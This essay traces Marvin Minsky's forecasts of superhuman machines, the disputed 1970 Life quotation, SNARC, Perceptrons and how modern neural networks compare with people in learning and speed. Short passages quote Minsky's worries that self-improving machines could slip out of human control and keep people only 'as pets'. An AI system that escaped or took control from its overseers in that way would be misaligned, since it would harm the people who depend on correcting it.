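# Marvin Minsky's expectation that machines would surpass human intelligence, and the arguments for and against it

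## What Minsky said machines would become, and by when

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician and one of the founders of artificial intelligence. He studied mathematics at Harvard and then at Princeton, where he built SNARC, an early neural-network learning machine. In 1958 he joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and a year later he and John McCarthy, another founder of the field, started the group that became MIT's AI laboratory. In 1969 he won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and published *Perceptrons*, a critical study of simple neural networks, with Seymour Papert. His later books, *The Society of Mind* (1986) and *The Emotion Machine* (2006), are mostly about how human minds work. MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines wrote in its obituary that many people in the early days doubted computers could ever match human intelligence,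 and that without Minsky's advocacy the field "might have foundered".

Most of Minsky's predictions were about programs. Brad Darrach's 1970 *Life* magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, defined a program as a set of instructions for dealing with a particular problem, a definition that is still useful. A computer can add 1 and 1 without having the answer stored, because someone has given it the rules of addition.

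An artificial neural network, by contrast, consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on another. The network learns from examples or trials rather than following written rules, and learning changes the weights until its behaviour is right often enough. For most of Minsky's career these networks were tiny. The history magazine American Heritage (2001) still described them as extremely crude, with thousands of artificial neurons compared with more than 10 billion real ones in a human head.

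A narrow system, whether programmed or trained, performs well on one kind of task and cannot carry that ability over to others. Mac Hack, a chess program of the 1960s, could beat some gifted amateurs but could only play chess. R1, a program that worked out the parts needed for computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, saved the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986 but could not do other kinds of work. General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, as an ordinary person does.

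### Can machines think, will they surpass people, and when?

People who quote Minsky often conflate the claims that machines can think, that they will surpass human intelligence, and that they will do so within a certain time, such as ten or thirty years. Surpassing human intelligence means doing better than people across nearly all mental tasks, not merely working faster or knowing more. Someone could accept that machines can think but doubt that they will ever surpass people, or accept both claims and have no idea when it will happen. A forecast can also be wrong about the date even if the other two claims are true.

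Minsky committed himself to the possibility of thinking machines before artificial intelligence had much to show. With McCarthy, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, he wrote the proposal for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which the field treats as its start. They conjectured that people could describe any feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The conjecture, as reprinted for the fiftieth anniversary in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, includes the phrase "in principle" and gives no year. The only forecast beside it is the modest one that a well-chosen group working together for a summer could make a significant advance on at least one problem, such as getting machines to use language or to improve themselves.

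A quarter of a century later, Minsky still defended the same position. *Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982) begins with the common opinion that computers will never really think, "Not now or ever". Minsky noted that people who hold this opinion agree that computers do many things a person would have to think to do, but dismiss the machine's performance as superficial imitation. In an undated interview on the website organism.earth, he was sympathetic to the doubters. He said the machines they know are typewriters and car engines, which plainly do not think or feel, and that they have no experience of complicated machines except for people. He described the mind as "many hundreds of different kinds of computers".

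In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, the science journalist John Horgan recounts Minsky's argument that science would explain the mind as it had explained life. Before Pasteur, Minsky told him, people had said that nobody could explain life mechanically. Minsky said that a machine built on the right theory would "start as a baby" and grow up by watching films and playing with things. The precedent shows that science can sometimes explain mysteries of this kind, but not that it must explain this one. Minsky put no date on any of this.

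### What he said and wrote in the 1960s

In 1961, when he was 33, Minsky said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He added that he thought Herbert Simon, another pioneer of the field, and Simon's colleagues shared this view. The quotation comes from Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many early AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. People who repeat the prediction often leave out the word "may".

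That same year Minsky took part in a panel discussion with John Pierce, then executive director of research at Bell Labs. Minsky said it was still possible, although he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it only had a larger memory. He was more willing to bet that the 704, with the right program, could read printed letters faster than a human, and eventually handwriting too. "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked, and he remarked on the tendency to talk about future things that nobody can prove will not happen. His complaint was fair, because a prediction without a date can never turn out wrong.

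Five years later, in the September 1966 issue of *Scientific American*, Minsky still gave no date, but he no longer hedged with "may". He expected programs that could improve themselves to set off "a rapid evolutionary process", and he wrote of "intellectually superior beings" on earth, whom people might or might not be able to control. The magazine reprinted the passage half a century later in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*.

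Minsky gave a date in 1967, in his textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*. Machines already played games, learned to play games, handled abstract mathematical problems and dealt with expressions in ordinary language. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". This is his clearest dated forecast in print, and it failed. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s. In 2001 American Heritage described decades in which researchers had found a simple children's story too hard for their programs.

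Minsky also claimed less in this sentence than people often assume. He wrote that machines would enter all but a "few compartments" of thought, but not that they would beat people in every field they entered.

Minsky's confidence rested on a belief that was common at the time. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, report that the first researchers in the field believed great chess playing held the core of human intellectual behaviour. If so, a good chess program would have been a large step towards general intelligence, but it turned out to be a narrow system. Some of Minsky's contemporaries were bolder than he was. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science by 1978.

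### The *Life* quotation

Minsky said he never made the prediction he is most famous for. It appeared in Darrach's article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. *Life* ran the article on 20 November 1970, according to the robot-history site cyberneticzoo, whose page *1967 – “Shakey”* includes a transcript. Darrach wrote that Minsky told him "with quiet certitude" that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to do anything from reading Shakespeare to greasing a car. The machine would then start to educate itself, reach genius level within a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. Darrach wrote that he had checked the timetable with others in the field. Many thought it somewhat wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common remark, but all agreed that such a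 machine would come.

Muehlhauser collects the evidence against the quotation. The historian Daniel Crevier reports that Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print, and issued a letter denouncing the article. McCorduck mentions a long rebuttal in her history of the field. Minsky himself called the quotation "made up" in an interview in a 1997 book edited by David Stork, but that was some 27 years after the event. No first-hand denial from 1970 has come to light, and Muehlhauser lists among his open questions whether anyone still has a copy of the rebuttal, and what it says.

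Darrach's reporting does not inspire much confidence either. He misspelled Shakey's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and gave Minsky's age as 42 when he had turned 43 that August. He wrote that Shakey was ready to roam the moon for months, while Crevier says the robot could barely manage a straight corridor. Bertram Raphael, one of Shakey's builders, told McCorduck that many direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. He also said his team had been changing from one computer system to another the whole time Darrach was there and had demonstrated nothing for him.

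Raphael's account fits the project's history. A first version of Shakey was complete late in 1969, and by the end of 1971 the team had replaced nearly everything except the vehicle. Still, the robot did perform the task that opens Darrach's article, in which it pushes a ramp up to a platform, climbs it and shoves a block off. The cyberneticzoo page has pictures of this task dated October 1969. Darrach may have worked from film or from what people told him and written it up as something he saw.

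Minsky's own writing supports only part of Darrach's account. Darrach also reports Minsky's worry about computers that design better computers, a spiral that "could get out of control", which matches what Minsky had published in *Scientific American* four years before. But the timetable of three to eight years is several times shorter than the generation Minsky had allowed in *Computation*, and elsewhere in the article Darrach describes Minsky and Papert as just beginning a two-year effort to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes.

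Short timetables did exist. The roboticist Hans Moravec later claimed that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. But in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Even "give us 15 years" would have been a minority view in that group. On balance, the three to eight years should not count as Minsky's forecast, and anyone who cites it should cite the denial too.

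### How the quotations changed in the retelling

In the same *Life* article, Minsky said that if computers ever got control, people might never get it back, and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In 2001 American Heritage quoted him as saying "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets", which it said he was "cocky enough to add" to his 1967 prediction. Unless he made a separate remark about pets that the sources for this report don't otherwise record, the magazine turned a worry about losing control into a boast and a possibility into a certainty, added a ten-year deadline, and changed the year.

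The magazine also trimmed the 1967 sentence without marking the omission. It cut "I am convinced" and the clause about the few compartments of intellect that would remain, so "within a generation" runs straight into "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". Simon's famous prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do has also been quoted without its qualifications. In the same passage, he expected people to keep their advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and jobs that involve dealing with others face to face.

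Careful writers also misquote Minsky. In *Life* the machine "will begin to educate itself", but in Muehlhauser's transcription it "will be able to educate itself", which is a weaker claim. According to Darrach, Minsky called the brain "a computer that happens to be made out of meat"; according to the book *Machinery of the Mind*, he called it a "meat machine".

In his statements of 1961, 1966 and 1967, Minsky referred to machines and programs and did not mention neural networks. People often report his expectation as a prediction about neural networks, which affects the whole debate. Fiction may have added to the confusion. Minsky advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and in Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, "Minsky and Good" show in the 1980s, then still in the future, how neural networks can be generated automatically, which makes the thinking computer HAL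 possible. Clarke invented this breakthrough, and Minsky came to doubt that such networks would be enough.

### The date disappears

By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how hard their problem was. Danny Hillis, later a student of Minsky's, visited the MIT laboratory as a freshman in 1974 and found a field in "explosive growth". When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and the methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on anything larger.

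Minsky's predictions of when this would happen changed accordingly. A 1981 article has him quoting McCarthy's estimate that a truly intelligent machine could arrive in "four to 400 years". In the 1997 interview he called this "realism" and said it had also been his view around 1970. He may have remembered correctly, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing the estimate before 1981, or of McCarthy using anything like it before 1977. According to American Heritage, which is not the most reliable source for his words, Minsky was admitting by 1982 that the AI problem was "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken". In 1984 he and Roger Schank, another AI researcher, told *Fortune* that the commercial programs then in fashion relied largely on techniques about twenty years old, which cheaper computers had made practical, and that real advances would have to wait for new ideas.

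A range of four to 400 years, which counted from 1981 runs from 1985 to 2381, is close to no forecast at all. But a wide range is honest if progress depends on ideas nobody has had yet, because then nobody can say how long it will take. McCarthy explained in 1977 that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. With a range this wide, though, events can't count in favour of the expectation as they happen, so it has to rest on the reasons behind it.

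Minsky continued to expect that machines would surpass human intelligence. In 1991 he told the interviewer Otto Laske that he was writing a thriller with the novelist Harry Harrison, with Minsky supplying the brain science and AI of the next century. Afflictor's *Could You Get Machines To The Point Where They Can Deal With The Intangibles Of Humanness?*, a blog post that reprints part of the conversation, gives 2023 as the year in which the fictional story takes place. In 1994 he published "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" in *Scientific American*. According to the summary in Afflictor's *Marvin Minsky*, he foresaw that nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, would carry intelligence forward instead of biology. When *Discover* magazine interviewed him as an old man, its editors promised readers "a plan for superhuman robot servants".

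He was harsher about the field's progress. In an interview with *MIT Technology Review* a few months before he died, he seemed to Hamacher (2015, *Marvin Minsky Reflects on a Life in AI*) not very impressed by the previous two decades. He thought big companies and good innovation did not mix. Yet he also argued in his later years that "somewhere down the line, some computers will become more intelligent than most people", though he said it was very hard to predict how soon this would happen. He still expected the outcome he had expected in 1961, but he no longer gave a date for it.

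## Neural networks that learn: what Minsky hoped for and why he doubted

Minsky built a neural network before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, which helps explain why people connect such networks with his expectation that machines would surpass human intelligence. But he gave up the approach within a few years and spent much of his later career explaining what he thought it lacked.

### How SNARC learned

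As a Harvard undergraduate in the late 1940s, Minsky wondered why a page of mathematics could make no sense for an hour and then suddenly seem trivial. He imagined the brain as a set of little relays, each with some probability of passing on a pulse, and looked for a way that rewards could shift those probabilities. He got the chance to try the idea in 1951, when the psychologist George Miller found a couple of thousand dollars from the Office of Naval Research. Minsky and Dean Edmonds, a fellow graduate student at Princeton, spent that summer at Harvard building SNARC (stochastic neural-analog reinforcement calculator) out of 300 vacuum tubes, a lot of motors and a surplus gyropilot from a B-24 bomber.

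SNARC had 40 artificial neurons. In 2019 the magazine The Scientist described how each one worked. A volume knob set the probability that a signal arriving at the neuron would get through. If it did, a capacitor kept a trace of the firing for a few seconds, and the firing engaged a magnetic clutch. When the experimenters pressed a reward button, a chain turned for all 40 neurons, but it moved only the knobs whose clutches were engaged. The reward therefore raised the probability only for neurons that had just fired. The knob positions were the machine's long-term memory and served the same function as weights in a modern neural network.

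Suppose that a signal has to pass through two units to reach the end of a maze, and that each unit passes a signal half the time. The chance of getting through both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the first success takes four tries on average. The reward then turns both knobs. If each turn adds 0.1, which is an invented figure, the chance of success rises to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and so on:

| Rewards so far | Chance that each unit passes the signal | Chance that the signal reaches the end | Average tries until the next reward |
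|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

After an average of about twelve tries, the signal gets through every time. The machine tries things at random, without being told which way to go, and the reward makes whatever worked more likely.

The rule can reward units that contributed nothing. If a third unit on a dead-end branch happens to fire in the same few seconds, its clutch engages too, and the reward raises its probability. Working out which parts of a machine deserve the reward is known as the credit-assignment problem, a name Minsky gave it in 1961. Long paths are also hard to learn. With ten units in a row instead of two, the chance of success on each try starts at one in 1,024, and until the first success there is no reward to learn from.

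Minsky and Edmonds called a signal running through the network a "rat", and probably followed it on an arrangement of lights. As the rewards accumulated, the rats made fewer wrong turns. A wiring accident let two or three rats run at once, and when one found a good path the others tended to follow it. Minsky had not expected SNARC to be very intelligent. His recollections include no count of trials, so SNARC can't be used to judge whether such a machine learns faster than a person.

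### Why he gave the approach up

Minsky explained his reasons to Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who profiled him for the *New Yorker* in 1981. He called SNARC basically Skinnerian, after B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who trained animals with rewards. Without a reward its behaviour was more or less random, and it "could never formulate a plan". In his 1954 doctoral thesis, he therefore gave the network a second memory, which recorded the stimulus that followed each response. Such a machine could search its memory to predict the result of a response, and choose a different one if the result looked bad. According to The Scientist, he changed direction for much the same reason. He felt that neural networks had no sense of expectation, which people need to fill gaps in what they perceive.

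He had also hoped that a big enough network, with enough memory loops, "might get lucky and acquire the ability to envision things in its head". He later called this idea naive. He decided that it was either a bad idea or would take thousands or millions of neurons, more than he could afford to build. The difference matters because the price of a million units has fallen enormously since the 1950s, which helps only if the idea was sound.

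Simulating the network on a computer might have settled the question, but the computers Minsky knew had about a hundred to a thousand memory registers, which he thought too few for any interesting learning. Rochester simulated several hundred neurons on an IBM 701, a large computer of the early 1950s, and brought a cubic foot of printouts to the Dartmouth workshop in 1956. He told Minsky that he was trying to see if anything was happening and couldn't see anything.

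By 1961 Minsky's doubts extended to simple learning methods in general. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the young field, he examined hill-climbing, in which a machine makes small changes to its settings and keeps going in whatever direction improves the result. He saw a great advantage in the method, because the effort of finding the right direction grows only in proportion to the number of settings. But in difficult problems, he wrote, a small change usually makes either no difference or a very large one. He compared such problems to a landscape of flat-topped mesas, where a machine that takes small steps wanders without learning anything. He doubted that any one simple mechanism would produce an efficient general problem-solver, and expected an intelligent machine to need many mechanisms arranged in hierarchies. He also thought that simple learning systems by themselves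 were useful only when the same situations kept recurring.

He published this in the same year he said machines might surpass people in general intelligence. He saw no conflict, because he expected those machines to do more than this kind of learning.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

Other researchers carried on with neural networks. The most prominent, Frank Rosenblatt, had attended the Bronx High School of Science with Minsky. In 1959 he built a machine called the Perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. It took input from 400 photocells and had 512 intermediate units, each randomly connected to at most 40 of the photocells. The intermediate units fed the output units that gave the answer, and learning adjusted only this last stage.

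Rosenblatt claimed that if any setting of the weights would make the machine recognise a pattern, his procedure would eventually find one. Minsky didn't believe this at first, but it turned out to be true, and he said he admired Rosenblatt tremendously for guessing it. The result does not show which patterns have such a setting. Minsky noticed that the machine could tell an E from an F when each stood alone, but failed when there were other marks nearby. He and Papert spent four years studying which patterns the machine could recognise, and published *Perceptrons* in 1969.

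The best-known limit concerns a single unit with two inputs, each of which is either 0 or 1. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total reaches a threshold, *t*. Call the weights *a* and *b*. To compute "either but not both", the unit has to meet four conditions:

| First input | Second input | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 < *t* |
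| 1 | 0 | yes | *a* ≥ *t* |
| 0 | 1 | yes | *b* ≥ *t* |
| 1 | 1 | no | *a* + *b* < *t* |

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives *a* + *b* ≥ 2*t*. Since *t* is positive, 2*t* is greater than *t*, so *a* + *b* must be too. But the last row requires *a* + *b* to be less than *t*. No weights can satisfy both requirements, so training cannot find any that work.

A machine with intermediate units can get round this if one of them receives both inputs. The machine adds 1 for each input that is on and subtracts 2 if both are on, so the total is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many inputs a single intermediate unit must receive for a given task. Many simple detectors can do the task side by side if that number stays small however large the picture gets, but not if it grows with the picture.

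Minsky and Papert proved that to compute parity, which means deciding whether the number of "on" inputs is odd, some unit has to look at all the inputs. Roughly, the proof is that only the count of "on" inputs matters, so all intermediate units that look at the same number of inputs can be given the same weight without changing the answer. The final total is then a polynomial in the count, and its degree is at most the number of inputs that the largest unit looks at. As the count goes from 0 to *n*, the right answer flips *n* times, so the polynomial has to cross the threshold *n* times, which requires a degree of at least *n*. Rosenblatt's machine would have needed a unit connected to all 400 photocells, but none of its units had more than 40 connections.

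Even with such a unit, the machine would need enormous weights. If the totals for odd and even counts have to differ by at least 1, the weight on the largest unit has to be at least 2^399, a 121-digit number. Minsky and Papert thought a machine could hardly be making an abstraction if storing its weights took more memory than listing all the figures.

Minsky and Papert also proved that deciding whether a figure is in one piece takes larger units as the picture grows. A small program that moves around the picture step by step can do it while remembering only two locations. This is probably the book's most interesting result for Minsky's wider argument, because it shows that some easy problems are hard for a machine that looks at everything at once and answers immediately.

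The book did not prove that networks with several layers of adjustable weights have the same limits. Two such layers can compute "either but not both", and can compute parity for any fixed number of inputs if each unit in the first layer receives all of them. Minsky and Papert judged intuitively that extending the perceptron to many layers would lead nowhere, but called testing that judgement an important research problem. Nobody at the time had a good way to train such a network.

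Many people took the book to mean that neural networks were a dead end. Minsky told Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969 and that the book "put a stop to those". He regretted this to some extent, saying that he and Papert had solved all the easy problems and left nothing for students to do. He also called the book "overkill", because a perceptron could do so much for such a simple device that nature probably used it somewhere. Papert told the story as a fairy tale about two sisters in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*. The sister who writes programs wants to keep the money of "Lord DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency, and two of her followers, Minsky and Papert, try to kill the sister who models neurons. When neural networks came back, Papert conceded that they had replaced the older kind of AI as the favoured child, according to The Scientist's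 *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*.

In *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview from January 2011, Minsky still said that a network which only passes signals from one layer to the next cannot learn to count the objects in a picture, because counting requires internal loops. He complained that a "false rumor" had persuaded people that a slightly different way of reinforcing the network escaped this limit. He was right that the theorem still holds and that a network of fixed size without loops cannot count without limit. But layered networks really could do more than perceptrons. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams reported that networks with an adjustable middle layer had learned "either but not both" and small cases of parity, which a single layer cannot do.

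### His complaints about "baby machines" and statistics

Minsky later criticised neural networks mostly for what they failed to do after they had learned something. In May 2003 a user called rick++ started an online discussion, *"father" of A.I. bashes kids*, about a *Wired* article in which Minsky had criticised the field. Minsky replied with roughly what he had told the reporter, since "the important parts did not get reported". He wrote that neural networks had often solved interesting problems but had never reached a high intellectual level. He thought this was because their designers had not given them the ability to reflect on what they had done, to find new ways of representing knowledge, or to make plans for new kinds of problem.

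He applied the same criticism to what he called baby machines, which were supposed to start with very little and learn the rest from experience. "You cannot teach algebra to a cat," he wrote, and he thought human infants could learn so much because they were born with the structures for thinking about why they succeeded or failed. He objected to baby machines without the right built-in structures, which is consistent with his remark to Horgan about a machine that would "start as a baby". He told Horgan in the same period that the mind consists of many layers of networks of learning machines, and his daughter Margaret told The Scientist that he expected neural networks to be one component of a truly intelligent machine.

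He was blunter in the Discover interview, where he estimated that 20,000 or 30,000 people were working on neural networks and 40,000 or 50,000 on statistical prediction, and said that almost none of them could get their systems to do much reasoning by analogy. He said a neural network can't do logical reasoning because, if it calculates probabilities, it can't understand what the numbers mean. He also complained that researchers would report that a machine read handwriting with 79 percent reliability without saying what it got wrong.

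Minsky's complaint about reporting is still a good one. His complaint about logic is now weak, at least as a claim about what networks can do, since they now solve hard mathematical problems. One could still object that networks don't understand the numbers, but that is a different objection, and it would apply to a person's neurons as well. His complaint about reflection is partly out of date. Current language models can write out a plan, check it and revise it, but they learned to do this from huge quantities of human text and further training, rather than through an architecture of the kind he wanted someone to design.

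### Did Minsky predict that neural networks would learn faster than people?

Some people credit Minsky with predicting that neural-network machines would learn to solve problems faster than people, but there is no record of him saying so. His forecasts of the 1960s do not mention neural networks, and his recorded comments on neural networks, from 1981 to 2011, mostly explain why they would not be enough. He may have made the prediction in an unrecorded lecture or conversation, but anyone who attributes it to him should be able to say where he made it.

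Minsky built SNARC, a neural network that learned, but his later forecast of very intelligent machines was not necessarily a forecast of better SNARCs. When he talked about speed, as in his bet on the IBM 704 as a reader of printed letters, he meant a machine with the right program. In 1961 his student James Slagle finished SAINT, a program that solved 84 of the 86 calculus problems Slagle set it, at about the speed of an MIT freshman and sometimes faster. SAINT searched through 26 standard forms and 18 methods that Slagle had supplied. It was not a neural network, and it did not learn how to solve the problems.

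The disputed *Life* quotation is closer, because it describes a machine that educates itself to genius level in a few months, much faster than people learn. But it doesn't mention neural networks.

Clarke's novel *2001* is the only one of these sources that links Minsky to a breakthrough in neural networks. In its passage about him and Good, people grow artificial brains much as human brains develop, and nobody can ever know exactly how a given artificial brain works because the details are millions of times too complex to understand. It isn't clear that Minsky had anything to do with this. He told *Discover* that he had advised on the look of the film's computer, HAL, but not on the plot, and that Kubrick wouldn't tell him what HAL would do. Good's part in the passage is easier to explain, since he had forecast an explosive development driven by machines.

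Clarke doesn't say how fast the artificial brains would learn compared with people. Combining the novel with the *Life* timetable, though, gives something very close to the prediction that people attribute to Minsky. The attribution may have arisen this way, but this is a guess, and no document shows anyone combining the two. The arrival of 2001 gave journalists a reason to return to the subject. *Scientific American* ran an article by Stix (2001), subtitled with the question of how close people were to building HAL.

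### How today's networks learn

The claim is worth testing whether or not Minsky made it, because today's most capable systems are neural networks. Most of them learn by a version of the hill-climbing he discussed in 1961, except that they descend towards a smaller error.

The training program gives the network an example and measures the difference between its output and the right answer as a single number, the error. It then works out for each weight whether raising it slightly would make the error larger or smaller, and by how much. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error and goes on to the next examples. The method for working out these effects for all the weights together is called backpropagation, because it starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers.

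Suppose a network has a single weight of 0.5, and it should output 3 when the input is 2. The network multiplies the input by the weight and gets 1, so the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so raising the weight reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes up by 0.8 to 1.3, the output becomes 2.6 and the squared error falls to 0.16. A second step takes the weight to 1.46, the output to 2.92 and the squared error to less than 0.01.

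This goes a long way towards solving the credit-assignment problem that SNARC had. In SNARC, a reward turned every engaged knob with the same crank, whether or not the unit had helped. Backpropagation gives each weight its own direction and size of step. It works because modern units respond gradually instead of switching at a threshold, so a small change in a weight usually produces a small change in the error. This leaves far fewer of Minsky's mesas, but some remain. Parity over a large number of inputs is still very hard to learn this way, because a network that uses all but one of the inputs does no better than chance, so there is no slope to follow.

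A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text contains the right answers. Developers then usually train the model further with rewards, making the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. This second stage is much closer to how SNARC learned. The model also writes its answer one piece at a time and reads back what it has written, which gives it the kind of loop that Minsky said a machine needs to count.

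### Learning in less time and learning from fewer examples

"Learning faster" can mean reaching a given level of skill in fewer hours or from fewer examples. Researchers call how few examples or trials a learner needs its sample efficiency. A machine can be much worse than a person at this and still finish first, because it gets through its examples so quickly. (Whether running faster makes a machine more intelligent is a separate question.)

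The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in far less time than any human player, but from far more games. In 2017 the laboratory DeepMind reported that the program, which started with the rules and no human games, had played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. No person has ever become that good at Go. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million.

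The early results on video games were similar. In 2015 DeepMind reported that a network had performed comparably to a professional games tester across 49 Atari games. The network had about 38 days of playing time on each game, more than 400 times the tester's roughly two hours of practice.

Six years later, Weirui Ye and colleagues closed most of this gap in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021). Their system, EfficientZero, had two hours of play on each of 26 games and scored somewhat above the human level on the median game. One reason is that it learns to predict what will happen after each move and uses the predictions to look ahead, much like the ability Minsky wanted to add to SNARC in his thesis. So neural networks don't always need more practice than people. But EfficientZero still did worse than people on some of the games, and these are simple games with a clear score.

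The gap in language is much larger. Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and at roughly three-quarters of a word each, this is about 11 trillion words. Children learn language from less than 100 million words, according to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text. The model was therefore trained on more than 100,000 times as much language as a child receives. A person reading without a break at 250 words a minute would need about 85,000 years to read that much, while Meta's computers processed it in months.

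The competition has shown that some of this is waste. In its first year, 2023, the best entries had 100 million words to learn from and outscored models trained on trillions of words. The tests were largely about grammar and simple language tasks. *BabyLM Turns 3*, the call for papers for 2025, kept the word limit and added a track in which a model can interact with a teacher while it learns. This makes the comparison with children fairer, since children get answers and corrections as well as words. But knowing grammar is a small part of what a large language model does, and nobody has shown that 100 million words would be enough for the rest.

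Comparisons with people also depend on what counts as an example. A child gets sights, sounds and touch along with words, so counting words alone overstates how efficiently children learn. Evolution also supplied some of the child's abilities before birth, which was Minsky's point about infants and cats. Arguably, a language model's training should be compared with evolution and childhood together. Once trained, a model can often pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its instructions, without any change to its weights, just as an adult can learn a card game in a few minutes.

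This reply is partly convincing, but it doesn't remove the difference. An adult who learns a card game quickly has read or heard perhaps a few hundred million words, while a language model has learned from trillions. Machines therefore learn language in much less time than people but need far more examples. In some games, they now need about as few examples as people do.

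## Does thinking faster make a machine more intelligent?

Language models need many examples to learn, but they make up for this with speed. Minsky expected speed to matter even more. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he wrote that people could one day design minds that think a million times faster than their own.

### The million-fold argument

Minsky started from a complaint about people. Everything takes us too long to learn, he wrote, "because our brains are so terribly slow". He thought that even the best prodigies learn no more than twice as quickly as everyone else, and he cited Thomas Landauer's estimate that people memorise no more than about two bits a second. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

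1. Events in computer chips already happen millions of times faster than events in brain cells.
2. Once people know what the parts of the brain do, they can build a replacement from artificial parts.
3. A mind made of faster parts thinks faster in the same proportion.
4. People can therefore build minds that think a million times faster than they do.

Minsky wrote that to a mind a million times faster than ours, half a minute might seem as long as a year, and an hour as long as a human lifetime. The arithmetic is right. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a year's thinking would take about 32 seconds. An hour would seem like a million hours, or about 114 years, which is close to the apparent limit of about 115 years on human life spans that Minsky noted earlier in the article.

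Computer chips are much faster than nerve cells. Signals cross a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, about 100 times a second on average, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). The clock in an ordinary processor ticks billions of times a second. Minsky also thought that people could copy a brain without knowing every detail of it, because each biological system has evolved to ignore most of what goes on inside the smaller systems it depends on. A copy would therefore only have to reproduce what each part does to the others.

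Minsky's third step, which he didn't spell out, is that a mind speeds up as much as its parts. This is the weakest step, because a brain makes up for its slow parts by using an enormous number of them at once. Bostrom multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and got roughly 10^17 operations a second. Moravec scaled up from the computing needed to do the retina's job and got 10^14. A processor doing a billion operations a second, one after another, would need more than a day to do what the brain does in one second on Moravec's estimate, and about three years on Bostrom's.

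A machine needs a huge number of parts working at once just to think as fast as a person. Thinking a million times faster on the same design would take 10^20 to 10^23 operations a second. Minsky expected nanotechnology to supply the parts, as computers the size of synapses. He may turn out to be right, but the speed of a single chip event doesn't show that he is.

Even if every step holds, the conclusion is about speed, and Minsky didn't claim in this article that speed would be enough. More time would help people learn, he wrote, but "longevity is not enough", because a brain must reach some limit to what it can learn. He also thought that flexible thinking needs several representations of the same knowledge, such as rules, pictures or networks of links. A program with only one representation breaks down when that one fails, and running it a million times faster makes it break down sooner.

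### What he meant by speed in 1985

Nine years earlier, Minsky had made what sounds like a much stronger claim: "Speed is what distinguishes intelligence." The sentence comes from *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky, 1985), an essay on whether people could talk to aliens. In it, an imaginary critic points out that coral animals build on a larger scale than the people who built the Pyramids. Minsky replies that coral animals don't really solve such problems. He writes that no bird discovers how to fly, because evolution used "a trillion bird-years" to discover it, whereas people needed "merely hundreds of person-years".

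Minsky wrote of person-years and didn't mention engineers, though retellings sometimes compare evolution with engineers. By his figures, people worked out how to fly one to ten billion times faster than evolution did. A few lines later he wrote of problems that people solve "trillions of times faster", which is more than his example supports. These numbers are rough impressions, and his point doesn't depend on them.

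Minsky was referring to the time it takes to solve a hard problem. He had just said that he would use "intelligence" in its usual sense, the ability to solve hard problems. An oriole builds a nest quickly, but the brain machinery it inherits for this can't solve a wide range of new problems. People's advantage over birds doesn't come from faster nerve cells either, since a bird's nerve cells are not billions of times slower than a person's.

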